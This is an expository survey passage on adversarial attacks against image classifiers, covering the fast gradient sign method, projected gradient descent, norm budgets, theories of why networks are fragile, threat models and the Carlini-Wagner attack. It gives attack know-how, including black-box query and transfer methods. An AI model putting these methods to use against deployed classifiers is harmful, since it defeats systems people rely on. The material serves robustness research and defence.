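This is the fast gradient sign method, which is fast because it needs only one gradient calculation per image. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. If these average 0.001 in a 224 by 224 image, a budget of one level raises the loss by 0.59, which multiplies the probability of the correct class by e^−0.59, or 0.55. If the network originally gave "cat" a probability of 72%, that falls to 40%, and if "dog" gets most of the remaining 60%, the label changes.

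The method ignores the size of each gradient entry. A value that barely affects the loss moves just as far as one that affects it strongly, because an L-infinity budget limits each value separately, and changing one value less doesn't allow another to change more. An L2 budget limits the combined size of all the changes, so the best perturbation changes each value in proportion to its gradient entry. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls this variant the Fast Gradient L2 method.

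The fast gradient sign method is exact for a linear classifier. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested it on one that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to 0.25, or about 64 levels. Changes that large are easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

### From panda to gibbon

The best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* uses a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one step of the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The network labelled the perturbation by itself as "nematode" (a kind of worm), with only 8.2% confidence.

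The paper says that a budget of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, which is one level, after GoogLeNet converts the pixel values. That fits a network whose inputs run from about −1 to 1, a range that *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) also gives as an example. This range has a width of 2, so one level is 2/255, or about 0.0078, and 0.007 is about nine-tenths of a level. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same budget would be about 1.8 levels.

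Elsayed and colleagues describe the panda perturbation as smaller than one level and note that a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot store it. If it was nine-tenths of a level, rounding would raise it to a full level, so a saved copy would contain a slightly stronger version of the same pattern.

Other budgets need the same caution. In the same 2014 paper, a CIFAR-10 network misclassified 87% of images attacked with a budget of 0.1, but the images had first been rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5. The budget was therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the range from black to white.

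In the panda example, each channel value has to contribute very little to the change in classification. The loss for "panda" was 0.55 before the attack. Afterwards the probability of "panda" was at most 0.7%, so the loss was at least 4.96. Spread evenly over 150,528 channel values, that rise of at least 4.4 comes to about 0.00003 per value.

### One large step and many small ones

The gradient describes the network only at the original image. Many networks use units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. As the image changes, some units switch on and others switch off, which changes the gradient. Suppose that raising one value increases the loss by 0.01 per level for three levels and then reduces it by 0.01 per level. A single step of eight levels lowers the loss by 0.02, while a step of three levels raises it by 0.03.

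An attacker can avoid much of this by taking small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and pulling back any value beyond the budget. A common version, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) compared the two approaches on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of eight levels. The percentages are the share of test images each network still labelled correctly.

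| Network | No attack | One step | 7 small steps | 20 small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Ten times wider | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

The wider network correctly classifies only about one in thirty images attacked in many steps, compared with a third of those attacked in one step. Mądry and colleagues also found that successful perturbations matched the original gradient less and less as the budget grew, and some pointed against it. With smaller budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear that one step worked about as well as many.

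Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, found a similar limit on ImageNet with Inception v3 and all 50,000 validation images. Changing each value by two levels in a single step halved the network's accuracy, but accuracy then stayed about the same up to 32 levels. If the loss were linear, a budget 16 times as large would increase it 16 times as much. Repeated steps of one level fooled the network more often than a single step for budgets below about 48 levels, and degraded the image less.

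The linear account still predicts the direction of a successful attack well. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* shifted an image of a handwritten 4 steadily along the direction given by the gradient's signs and recorded the network's ten scores. Each score followed a series of straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes. Adversarial examples therefore occupy broad regions rather than tiny isolated pockets, and an approximate direction is enough to reach them.

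### Converting between L-infinity and L2 budgets

If every one of *n* values changes by exactly ε, the L2 norm is the square root of n × ε², which is ε√n. For 8/255 on a 224 by 224 image, that is 0.0314 × 388, or about 12.2. For a CIFAR-10 image it is 1.74. (The true figure is slightly lower if some values are already near 0 or 255 and have no room to move.)

Changing every value in the picture by eight levels gives an L-infinity norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of 12.2. Changing a square of 7 by 7 pixels from black to white gives nearly the same L2 norm, 12.1, but the square is plain to see even though it covers only a thousandth of the picture. In a CIFAR-10 image, turning a single black pixel white gives about the same L2 norm as changing every value by eight levels.

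An L-infinity budget of ε allows any image in a box around the original. The nearest point on each face of the box is at an L2 distance of ε, but the corners are at ε√n, where n is the number of pixel values. For a 224 by 224 color image, that is 388 times as far. The fast gradient sign method moves directly to a corner, unless some gradient entries are zero or pixel values reach the limits of their valid range, so it uses the greatest L2 distance the budget allows.

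This makes a guarantee in one norm much weaker when converted to the other. Suppose someone proves that no change with an L2 norm of up to 1 can alter a classifier's decision on a 224 by 224 image. The proof covers a change in one channel value from its minimum to its maximum, but if every value changes equally, it covers only 1/388 per value, or about two-thirds of a level. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) shows that this is a practical problem for random smoothing, a method that proves robustness by classifying many noisy copies of an image. Using this method to defend against an L-infinity budget of ε is almost as hard as defending against an L2 budget of ε√n, and for large enough images the noise needed hides the image content.

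## Why trained classifiers are so sensitive

A classifier can be fragile because many tiny changes that push its output in the same direction add up, but this does not explain why training keeps producing fragile classifiers. The main proposed explanations are patterns in the images, too little data or too few parameters, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, and a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Several can be true at once.

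### Patterns that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that images contain faint patterns that predict the label, and that classifiers learn them because training rewards anything that reduces the loss. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst change within the perturbation budget. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. The outline of a dog is presumably robust, while a faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of dogs may not be.

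To test this, they trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, then took each training image (say a dog), picked a class (say frog) and perturbed the image until the network classified it as a frog. They limited the perturbation to an L2 norm of 0.5, a root-mean-square change of about 2.3 levels, so a person would still see a dog. They then labelled the perturbed image "frog", trained a new network from scratch only on images made this way, and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. They repeated this on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and crab.

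| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, labels picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the fixed rule labels every dog in the training set as a frog, every frog as a horse, and so on. A network that learned from visible shapes would call the dogs in the test set frogs and score close to zero. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the 43.7% accuracy must come from something in the perturbations that also helps to classify ordinary pictures.

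In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by a robust network. They had made that network by adversarial training, which repeatedly generates new attacks on the training images and teaches the network to label the attacked images correctly. A network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images had 85.4% accuracy on unaltered test images and 48.2% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25. A network trained in the same way on the original images had 95.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 4.5% under the same attack. Since the training method was the same, the difference in robustness came from the data.

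The theory also explains why a perturbation made for one network often transfers to another, fooling it too. Networks trained on similar pictures are likely to learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found that network designs that learned more from the mislabelled set were also easier to fool with perturbations made for the original network.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several published replies, Goh (2019) tested whether the perturbations carried faint traces of robust features. They did when the labels were random, and a linear classifier that used only robust features scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test images after training on that set. With the fixed rule it scored 6.8%, below chance, so leakage can't explain the 43.7%.

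*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images are unperturbed. Wallace trained a network for two passes through CIFAR-10, kept the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong predictions. A new network trained only on these images scored 49.7% on the test set. Wallace also used a network trained on handwritten digits to assign digit labels to pictures of clothing. A new network trained only on the clothing with those labels recognised 91% of real digits. Wallace concludes that the labels leak information about the first network, so the second partly copies it. The original team replies in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that copying features would not help on real test images unless the features were useful.

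Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found perturbations that fooled one CIFAR-10 network while leaving ten others unaffected. With a budget of 8/255, they succeeded on 98.6% of images but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, the new network scored 2.5% on ordinary test images, compared with 23.7% for the standard attack. These perturbations apparently exploit quirks of a single network and contain nothing useful about the classes. This also counts against Wallace's explanation, since the wrong labels again came from a trained network, but the new network learned almost nothing useful from them.

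Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are bugs of this sort and claim only that fixing the bugs would not be enough. Neither side measured what share of ordinary vulnerability comes from useful features, and the experiments do not settle it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls examples that don't directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs".

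It is also unclear what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical commentary, asks whether they are real aspects of the world that people fail to perceive. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2023 argument that they help only in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. That would make them shortcuts for one kind of task rather than general facts about pictures. *Natural Jammers* also describes unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' errors to non-robust features, which can predict the label on average but still mislead on a particular picture.

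### Too little data or too few parameters

Perhaps ordinary training sets are large enough for accuracy but not for robustness. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple model with two classes. Each image has *n* channel values and is the average image of its class plus independent Gaussian noise. The two class averages are negatives of each other, with entries of about 1 in size. The standard deviation of the noise in each value can be as large as a small constant times $n^{1/4}$. With that much noise and a large *n*, any single value is weak evidence of the class, but all *n* together identify it.

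In this model, one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. But when an attacker can change each value by ε, any learning method needs at least about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n}$ examples (ignoring a logarithmic factor) to do better than guessing.

A rough calculation shows where the gap comes from. If a classifier uses its one training image as its weights, then on a new image from the same class, the matching parts of the two images add up to a lead of about *n*. But the weights are mostly noise of size $n^{1/4}$, so the attacker gains ε times the sum of their absolute values, or about $\varepsilon \times n \times n^{1/4}$. For large images, this exceeds the lead. Averaging *N* training images shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √*N*, and the attacker's gain falls below the lead once *N* exceeds roughly $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n}$. By this formula, an image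 of 224 by 224 pixels needs seven times as many examples as a CIFAR-10 image.

The result depends on how the noise is distributed. In a second model, every value is either black or white. Linear classifiers still need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to black or white does not, because the rounding erases small changes. Schmidt and colleagues suggest this is why robustness is comparatively easy to achieve on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly black or white.

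Their CIFAR-10 experiment fits the theory. An adversarially trained network correctly classified nearly all its training images under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. It correctly classified about 87% of unaltered test images, so it was mainly the network's robustness that failed to generalise. Ilyas and colleagues object that a shortage of data can't be the full explanation, because a new network would not learn to recognise the target class from perturbations that merely exploited gaps in the training set. They see the theorem as a consequence of their own account, in which a robust learner needs more images because it has to discard the non-robust features and so gets less information from each image.

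Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a related result about the size of the model. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of L2 distance in its input. Suppose a model has *p* parameters and learns from *N* examples of *n* values each. If it fits the training labels more closely than the randomness in those labels justifies, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

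$$\sqrt{\frac{N \times n}{p}}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. About *N* parameters are enough to fit the labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about *N* × *n*. Taken literally, that is 154 million parameters for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

The theorem makes three assumptions. The labels must be partly random. The model's output must vary smoothly with its parameters, whose values must not be enormous. And the images must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. The proof depends mainly on this last assumption. A nearly constant function with Lipschitz constant *L* matches *N* random labels with a probability of only about $e^{-Nn/L^2}$. A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ different functions, so one of them is likely to match only if *p* is at least about $Nn/L^2$.

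Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and kept rising up to about 3 million. The law suggests 1 to 10 million parameters if the digits vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions rather than 784. For ImageNet, they estimate at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call this comparison highly speculative. The law concerns the fit to training data and uses the L2 norm, whereas the experiments measured accuracy on new images and used the L-infinity norm.

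Later work has made the law more general without making it much more precise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves versions without the isoperimetry assumption, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs and data points that depend on one another. The explicit bound in the 2026 paper, like the original one, divides by 512. The law therefore describes how robustness scales but does not give a usable minimum size for a particular network.

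Size is also not sufficient. With ordinary training, even the tenfold wider network of Mądry and colleagues was easy to fool.

Nakkiran shows that fitting random labels can make a network sensitive to tiny changes. Each image in the demonstration is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1) with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per value. But a network trained until it had memorised nearly all 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data. The images contain no faint patterns that predict the label in any ordinary sense, so non-robust features can't be the cause.

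### Errors close to almost every point

A third account is based on how far a typical picture is from the nearest error, since no classifier is perfect. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network has to tell which. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet a gradient search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

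"Adversarial Spheres" proved that if any classifier gets a fixed share of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most proportional to 1/√*n*, however the errors are arranged. For an error rate of 1%, the upper bound is about 2.3/√*n*, or 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in 150,528. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. Even if all the errors are in a single cap around the north pole, a cap covering 1% of the surface has to reach almost to the equator, where nearly all the other points are.

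This explains why a classifier that makes few errors has one near every point, but not why it makes any errors at all. On the same spheres, a simpler network trained on 50 million points learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. When trained on only 1 million points, the same network had adversarial examples, although it made no errors on 20 million random test points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that gives a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

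Real images are also not spread evenly over a sphere. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay an L2 distance of 6.59 from a typical digit. For an actual network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a classifier with about that error rate to be roughly five times as robust.

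Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a similar theorem for images whose values lie between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. The probability that a random image of that class is misclassified, or can be by a change with an L2 norm of at most ε, is at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

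where *U* measures how concentrated the class is. If its images were spread evenly over all possible pictures, *U* would be 1, and 99.97% of them would be within a distance of 1 of an error. In a 224 by 224 image that is about two-thirds of a level per value.

Photographs are far more concentrated than that. If each value in a class kept to half its range, independently of the others, *U* would be 2 to the power of 150,528. The theorem would then guarantee errors only at a root-mean-square change of about 85 levels, which anyone could see. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises the more general objection that proofs of this type rely on most points lying near the edge of their class and fail if natural images lie well inside it.

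Shafahi and colleagues themselves conclude that dimension is not the main cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that doubling the width and height doubles the L2 change needed to fool every possible classifier. Since the L2 norm of the image also doubles, resisting such changes is no harder. They then compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 images, which have nearly the same number of values (3,136 and 3,072). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images.

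Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply the geometry to noisy versions of a real image, because their distribution is known exactly. For a linear classifier, the error rate in Gaussian noise determines the distance from the image to the decision boundary. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 (about 25 levels) and causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is at an L2 distance of 0.23. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original, 24 times as far. Ford and colleagues measured the error rate and the distance to the nearest error for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and the results for most images were close to the linear prediction. Adversarial examples are therefore about as close as the networks' mistakes in visible noise would suggest. Ilyas and colleagues reply that this does not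 explain why networks make those mistakes.

People see the same high-dimensional pictures as classifiers do, yet a faint perturbation seldom makes them name a different object. High dimension alone evidently does not force errors near every picture. But the theorem that Ford and colleagues use holds for any classifier, including a human observer who always gives the same answer to the same picture. If that observer mislabelled 1% of noisy copies of an image, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies would be within 0.23 of a picture that the observer would get wrong.

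People could avoid nearby errors by making almost no errors in noise, where Ford and colleagues describe networks as "distinctly subhuman". But a lower error rate alone would not be enough, because under the linear formula, cutting it from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error, to 0.48. People may also have nearby errors that nobody has found, since nobody can calculate a gradient for a human brain.

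### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

If faint patterns help a classifier on ordinary images, a classifier that ignores them should be less accurate on those images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) makes this argument using a toy model with one strong feature and many weak ones.

Suppose every example is a cat (+1) or a dog (−1). A strong feature equals the correct value 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also 10,000 weak features, each with an average of +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs and bell-curve noise of standard deviation 1. One weak feature gives the right answer only 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01, and the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training would favour the weak features.

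An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can move the weak features of a cat from an average of +0.03 to −0.03, and the accuracy of a classifier that relies on them then drops from 99.9% to 0.1%. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst, so a classifier that uses only that feature stays at 95% accuracy.

No other way of combining the features avoids the trade-off. An attacked cat whose strong feature is correct looks exactly like an unaltered dog whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier has to give both the same label. The strong feature is correct in 95% of attacked cats and wrong in 5% of unaltered dogs. Accuracy under this attack can therefore be at most 19 times the error rate on unaltered examples, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy gets at most 19% right under attack.

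The conflict exists only if the strong feature is sometimes wrong. If it were always right, a classifier that used it alone would be both perfectly accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that real image collections are closer to this second case, because in four of them images of different classes are much farther apart than the usual perturbation budgets. If every cat picture is more than twice the budget away from every dog picture, a rule that assigns the label of the nearest class makes no errors, even under attack. The accuracy that robust networks lose in practice would then come from flaws in the training methods.

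That reply shows only that a good classifier exists for the pictures in the collection. Bubeck and Sellke point out that random points in high dimensions are almost always far apart, so a smooth function can fit them even if their labels are random. A gap between the sampled pictures of cats and dogs therefore doesn't prove that there is a gap between all possible pictures of them, or that a network could find the boundary from the available data. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies classes that a flat boundary separates with a margin. Even for these classes, the number of examples needed for robustness can grow with the dimension, while the number needed for ordinary accuracy need not depend on it.

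### Concepts that share directions

One possible cause, examined in two 2025 papers, is how networks store information. A layer with 100 dimensions can represent 1,000 concepts as directions only if those directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. A perturbation that pushes the layer's activations along one direction therefore also changes how strongly the layer represents other concepts, and many small changes may add up to a wrong label.

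*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) shows that superposition, the overlap between features, is enough to cause vulnerability in artificial settings where the researchers control the overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition may even be the primary cause. In its toy models, changing the amount of superposition changes robustness, and adversarial training changes the amount of superposition. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, the paper reports only that adversarial training changes superposition. This is weaker evidence, because adversarial training could change superposition as a side effect while making the network robust in some other way.

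Stevinson and colleagues present their explanation as a complement to the older ones. It is compatible with the non-robust features explanation, because a network that learns many faint patterns has to fit more features into the same space.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

Transfer is the clearest test of whether a perturbation uses patterns in the data. A perturbation that does should fool other networks and teach a new network something about real images, while one that exploits a single network's quirks should do neither. In Nakkiran's experiments, these two effects appeared or disappeared together. But superposition could also produce transfer if different networks pack their concepts in similar ways, so transfer alone isn't enough to tell superposition from non-robust features. Better evidence would be a real network with less superposition that still learned the same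 faint patterns.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension by enlarging images of digits, which adds pixels without changing the content. The best achievable robustness, relative to the size of the picture, stays the same. Ordinary networks, however, became much easier to fool on the larger digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weak training. Adversarially trained networks followed the theoretical prediction closely.

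Given the link to noise, a defence that moves errors farther from the original image should also reduce mistakes in visible noise. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training did both on CIFAR-10. But the adversarially trained network also departed most from the linear prediction. Its errors were farther away than its accuracy in noise implied, so that accuracy did not fully explain its robustness.

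More data should help if the problem is a lack of data, but not if accuracy and robustness truly conflict. In the toy model, the limit of 19 times the error rate remains even with unlimited examples. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, enough examples remove the problem for moderate perturbation budgets. When they trained networks on different fractions of a dataset of photographed house numbers, accuracy under attack kept improving with more data well after accuracy on unaltered images had levelled off.

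## What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A classifier that withstands one attacker may fail against another who knows more about it or has more freedom to alter the image. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the system and what changes the attacker may make. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either untestable or trivially false. For example, the claim is false if the attacker has no limits, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

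The threat model also determines what counts as breaking a defence. Suppose its designers claim it withstands changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.5. An attack with an L-infinity norm of 0.1 can have an L2 norm of 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, so its success would be informative but would not refute the claim.

In most research on faint perturbations, the attacker receives an image *x* with correct label *y* and looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss *J* the most. With pixel values in levels, the problem is

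$$\max_{\delta}\; J(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad 0\le x_i+\delta_i\le 255$$

The first condition is the budget, and the second keeps the result a valid picture.

### Any wrong label or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong label the attacker chose. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes these goals as $C(x^{adv}) \ne y$ and $C(x^{adv}) = y^*$, where $C$ is the classifier, $x^{adv}$ is the perturbed image, $y$ is the correct label and $y^*$ is the attacker's chosen label. In a targeted attack, the attacker usually lowers the loss for $y^*$ instead of raising the loss for $y$.

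Carlini and Wagner measured how much the choice of label matters. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images on an undefended network, and the table gives the average size of the smallest changes they found.

| Wrong label | L-infinity norm | L2 norm | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest of the nine | 2.3 levels | 0.17 | 5.9 |
| Picked at random | 3.3 levels | 0.33 | 13 |
| Hardest of the nine | 4.8 levels | 0.51 | 24 |

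The hardest label takes two to four times as much change as the easiest. The figures in the first row are somewhat too low, because the network was only 80% accurate and an image it already mislabels needs no change.

Some attackers care about only one kind of error. A malware author wants a detector to classify a malicious program as harmless and gains nothing if it flags a harmless one as malicious.

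### Full access, queries and substitutes

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and any defence built around it, and so can calculate gradients directly. Few real attackers know this much, but *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that white-box tests became the norm because they allow the strongest attacks and so measure robustness most accurately. Carlini and colleagues also cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet this standard, but a fixed list of numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

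A black-box attacker cannot see the model's parameters but may be able to submit images and see the results. If the system returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. Testing each value of a 224 by 224 colour image separately would take more than 150,000 queries, so practical methods change many values at once or search more selectively. If the system returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that gets the wrong label and move it towards the original in small steps, keeping only those that preserve the wrong label. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A limit on queries is therefore a meaningful part of a threat model.

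An attacker who cannot query the system can still attack a substitute model and hope that the perturbation transfers. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues tested this in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) on 1,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet-50 as the substitute and a perturbation budget of 16/255. An attack from the fast gradient sign family succeeded on 100% of images against ResNet-50 and on 72% against VGG-16, which has a similar design. It succeeded on only 15.7% against ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

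Their own attack reached 92.8% on VGG-16 and 71.3% on ViT-B/16. It alters the compressed code from which an image generator rebuilds the picture, which gives smoother changes than altering pixels directly. The comparison may slightly favour this attack, because it penalises changes larger than 16/255 but does not forbid them. Even so, keeping a model's parameters secret is evidently weak protection if attackers can obtain other models trained for the same task.

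A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. If a defence appears to resist white-box attacks better than black-box ones, the white-box search must have missed some adversarial perturbations.

### Four ways to limit a change

Besides the L-infinity, L2 and L0 norms, researchers use the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. For the earlier perturbation of four grey pixels, (+3, 0, −4, 0), the L1 norm is 7 levels. The table gives common budgets on the scale from 0 to 1.

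| Norm | What it permits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | A small change to every value | 8/255 | 4/255 for defences, 16/255 for transfer attacks |
| L2 | A faint change everywhere or a stronger one in a small area | 0.5 | 3 |
| L1 | A fixed total of change, often concentrated on few values | 4 | 20 |
| L0 | Any change to a limited number of values or pixels | No settled figure | No settled figure |

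*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) traces the 8/255 standard for CIFAR-10 to Mądry and colleagues' work on adversarial training. *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) is one of many later papers that trained with it. The L1 figures are the main budgets in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026). These numbers are conventions, and none marks a threshold of human vision. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) observe that researchers often choose the budget arbitrarily and justify it by looking at a few examples. They instead set each budget so that the attack cut a model's accuracy to a third of its normal value, which makes different norms easier to compare.

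An L1 budget of 4 allows 1,020 levels of change in total. On a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker could move four values from 0 to 255, or a third of the 3,072 values by one level each. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows 24 times as much total change, but no value can move more than eight levels.

Shirian and colleagues tested whether L1 attacks depend on large changes to a few values. They kept the L1 limit on total change and added a cap on the change to any single value. On ImageNet, a standard L1 attack fooled ResNet-50 on 89% of the images it had classified correctly. With a cap of four levels, the attack still succeeded on 85%, because it spread the same total change over more values. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, attacks capped at 32 levels or fewer kept a median of 97% of their original success rate. But trimming a finished perturbation to fit the cap worked far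 worse than searching within the cap from the start, by up to 88 percentage points. A test of a limited attacker therefore has to apply those limits during the search.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent is the usual way of looking for the worst perturbation within a budget. In its L-infinity version, each step updates the perturbation as follows:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_t + \alpha\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x+\delta_t,\,y))\big)$$

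Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any result that breaks the rules to the nearest one that obeys them. (The name says "descent" because optimisation software normally minimises. The attack climbs the loss.)

With a budget of eight levels, the attacker may change an image value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and a value of 250 to anything from 242 to 255, the maximum.

1. The attack adds a random perturbation within the budget. Suppose it gives 123 and 251.
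2. It calculates the gradient at this altered image. If both entries are positive, the values rise to 125 and 253.
3. It recalculates the gradient and steps again, to 127 and 255.
4. Another step up would give 129 and 257. The projection pulls the first value back to 128, the edge of the budget, and the second back to 255, the brightest possible level.
5. If the gradient entry for the first value now turns negative, that value drops to 126 while the other stays at 255. The attack continues like this for a set number of steps, often from several random starting points.

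Other norms need a different projection. If the perturbation has grown to an L2 norm of 0.6 and the budget is 0.5, the attack multiplies every change by 0.5/0.6. For an L1 budget it subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets any that would fall below zero to zero. Changes of 5, 3 and 1 levels with a budget of 5 become 3.5, 1.5 and 0. This removes the smallest changes first, which helps to explain why L1 attacks tend to concentrate on few values. (If a value also hits black or white, the calculation has to respect that limit too.)

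An attacker's search may end at a local peak of the loss and miss a higher one. Finding an adversarial example proves that the classifier is vulnerable on that image, but one may still exist when the search fails. Test suites such as AutoAttack therefore combine several attacks.

### The smallest change that works

Carlini and Wagner pose the problem the other way round. They fix the wrong label and look for the smallest perturbation that produces it. A label changes abruptly at the decision boundary, which gives a gradient method nothing to follow, so they replace "the label is *t*" with a number that falls smoothly to zero as the image approaches the boundary:

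$$f(x+\delta) = \max\big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i - Z_t,\; 0\big)$$

*Z* stands for the classifier's scores before the softmax. In the earlier example with scores of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for ship, *f* is 1 if the target is dog and 4 if it is ship. The L2 version of the attack then minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta)$$

where the constant *c* sets how much the label matters compared with the size of the change.

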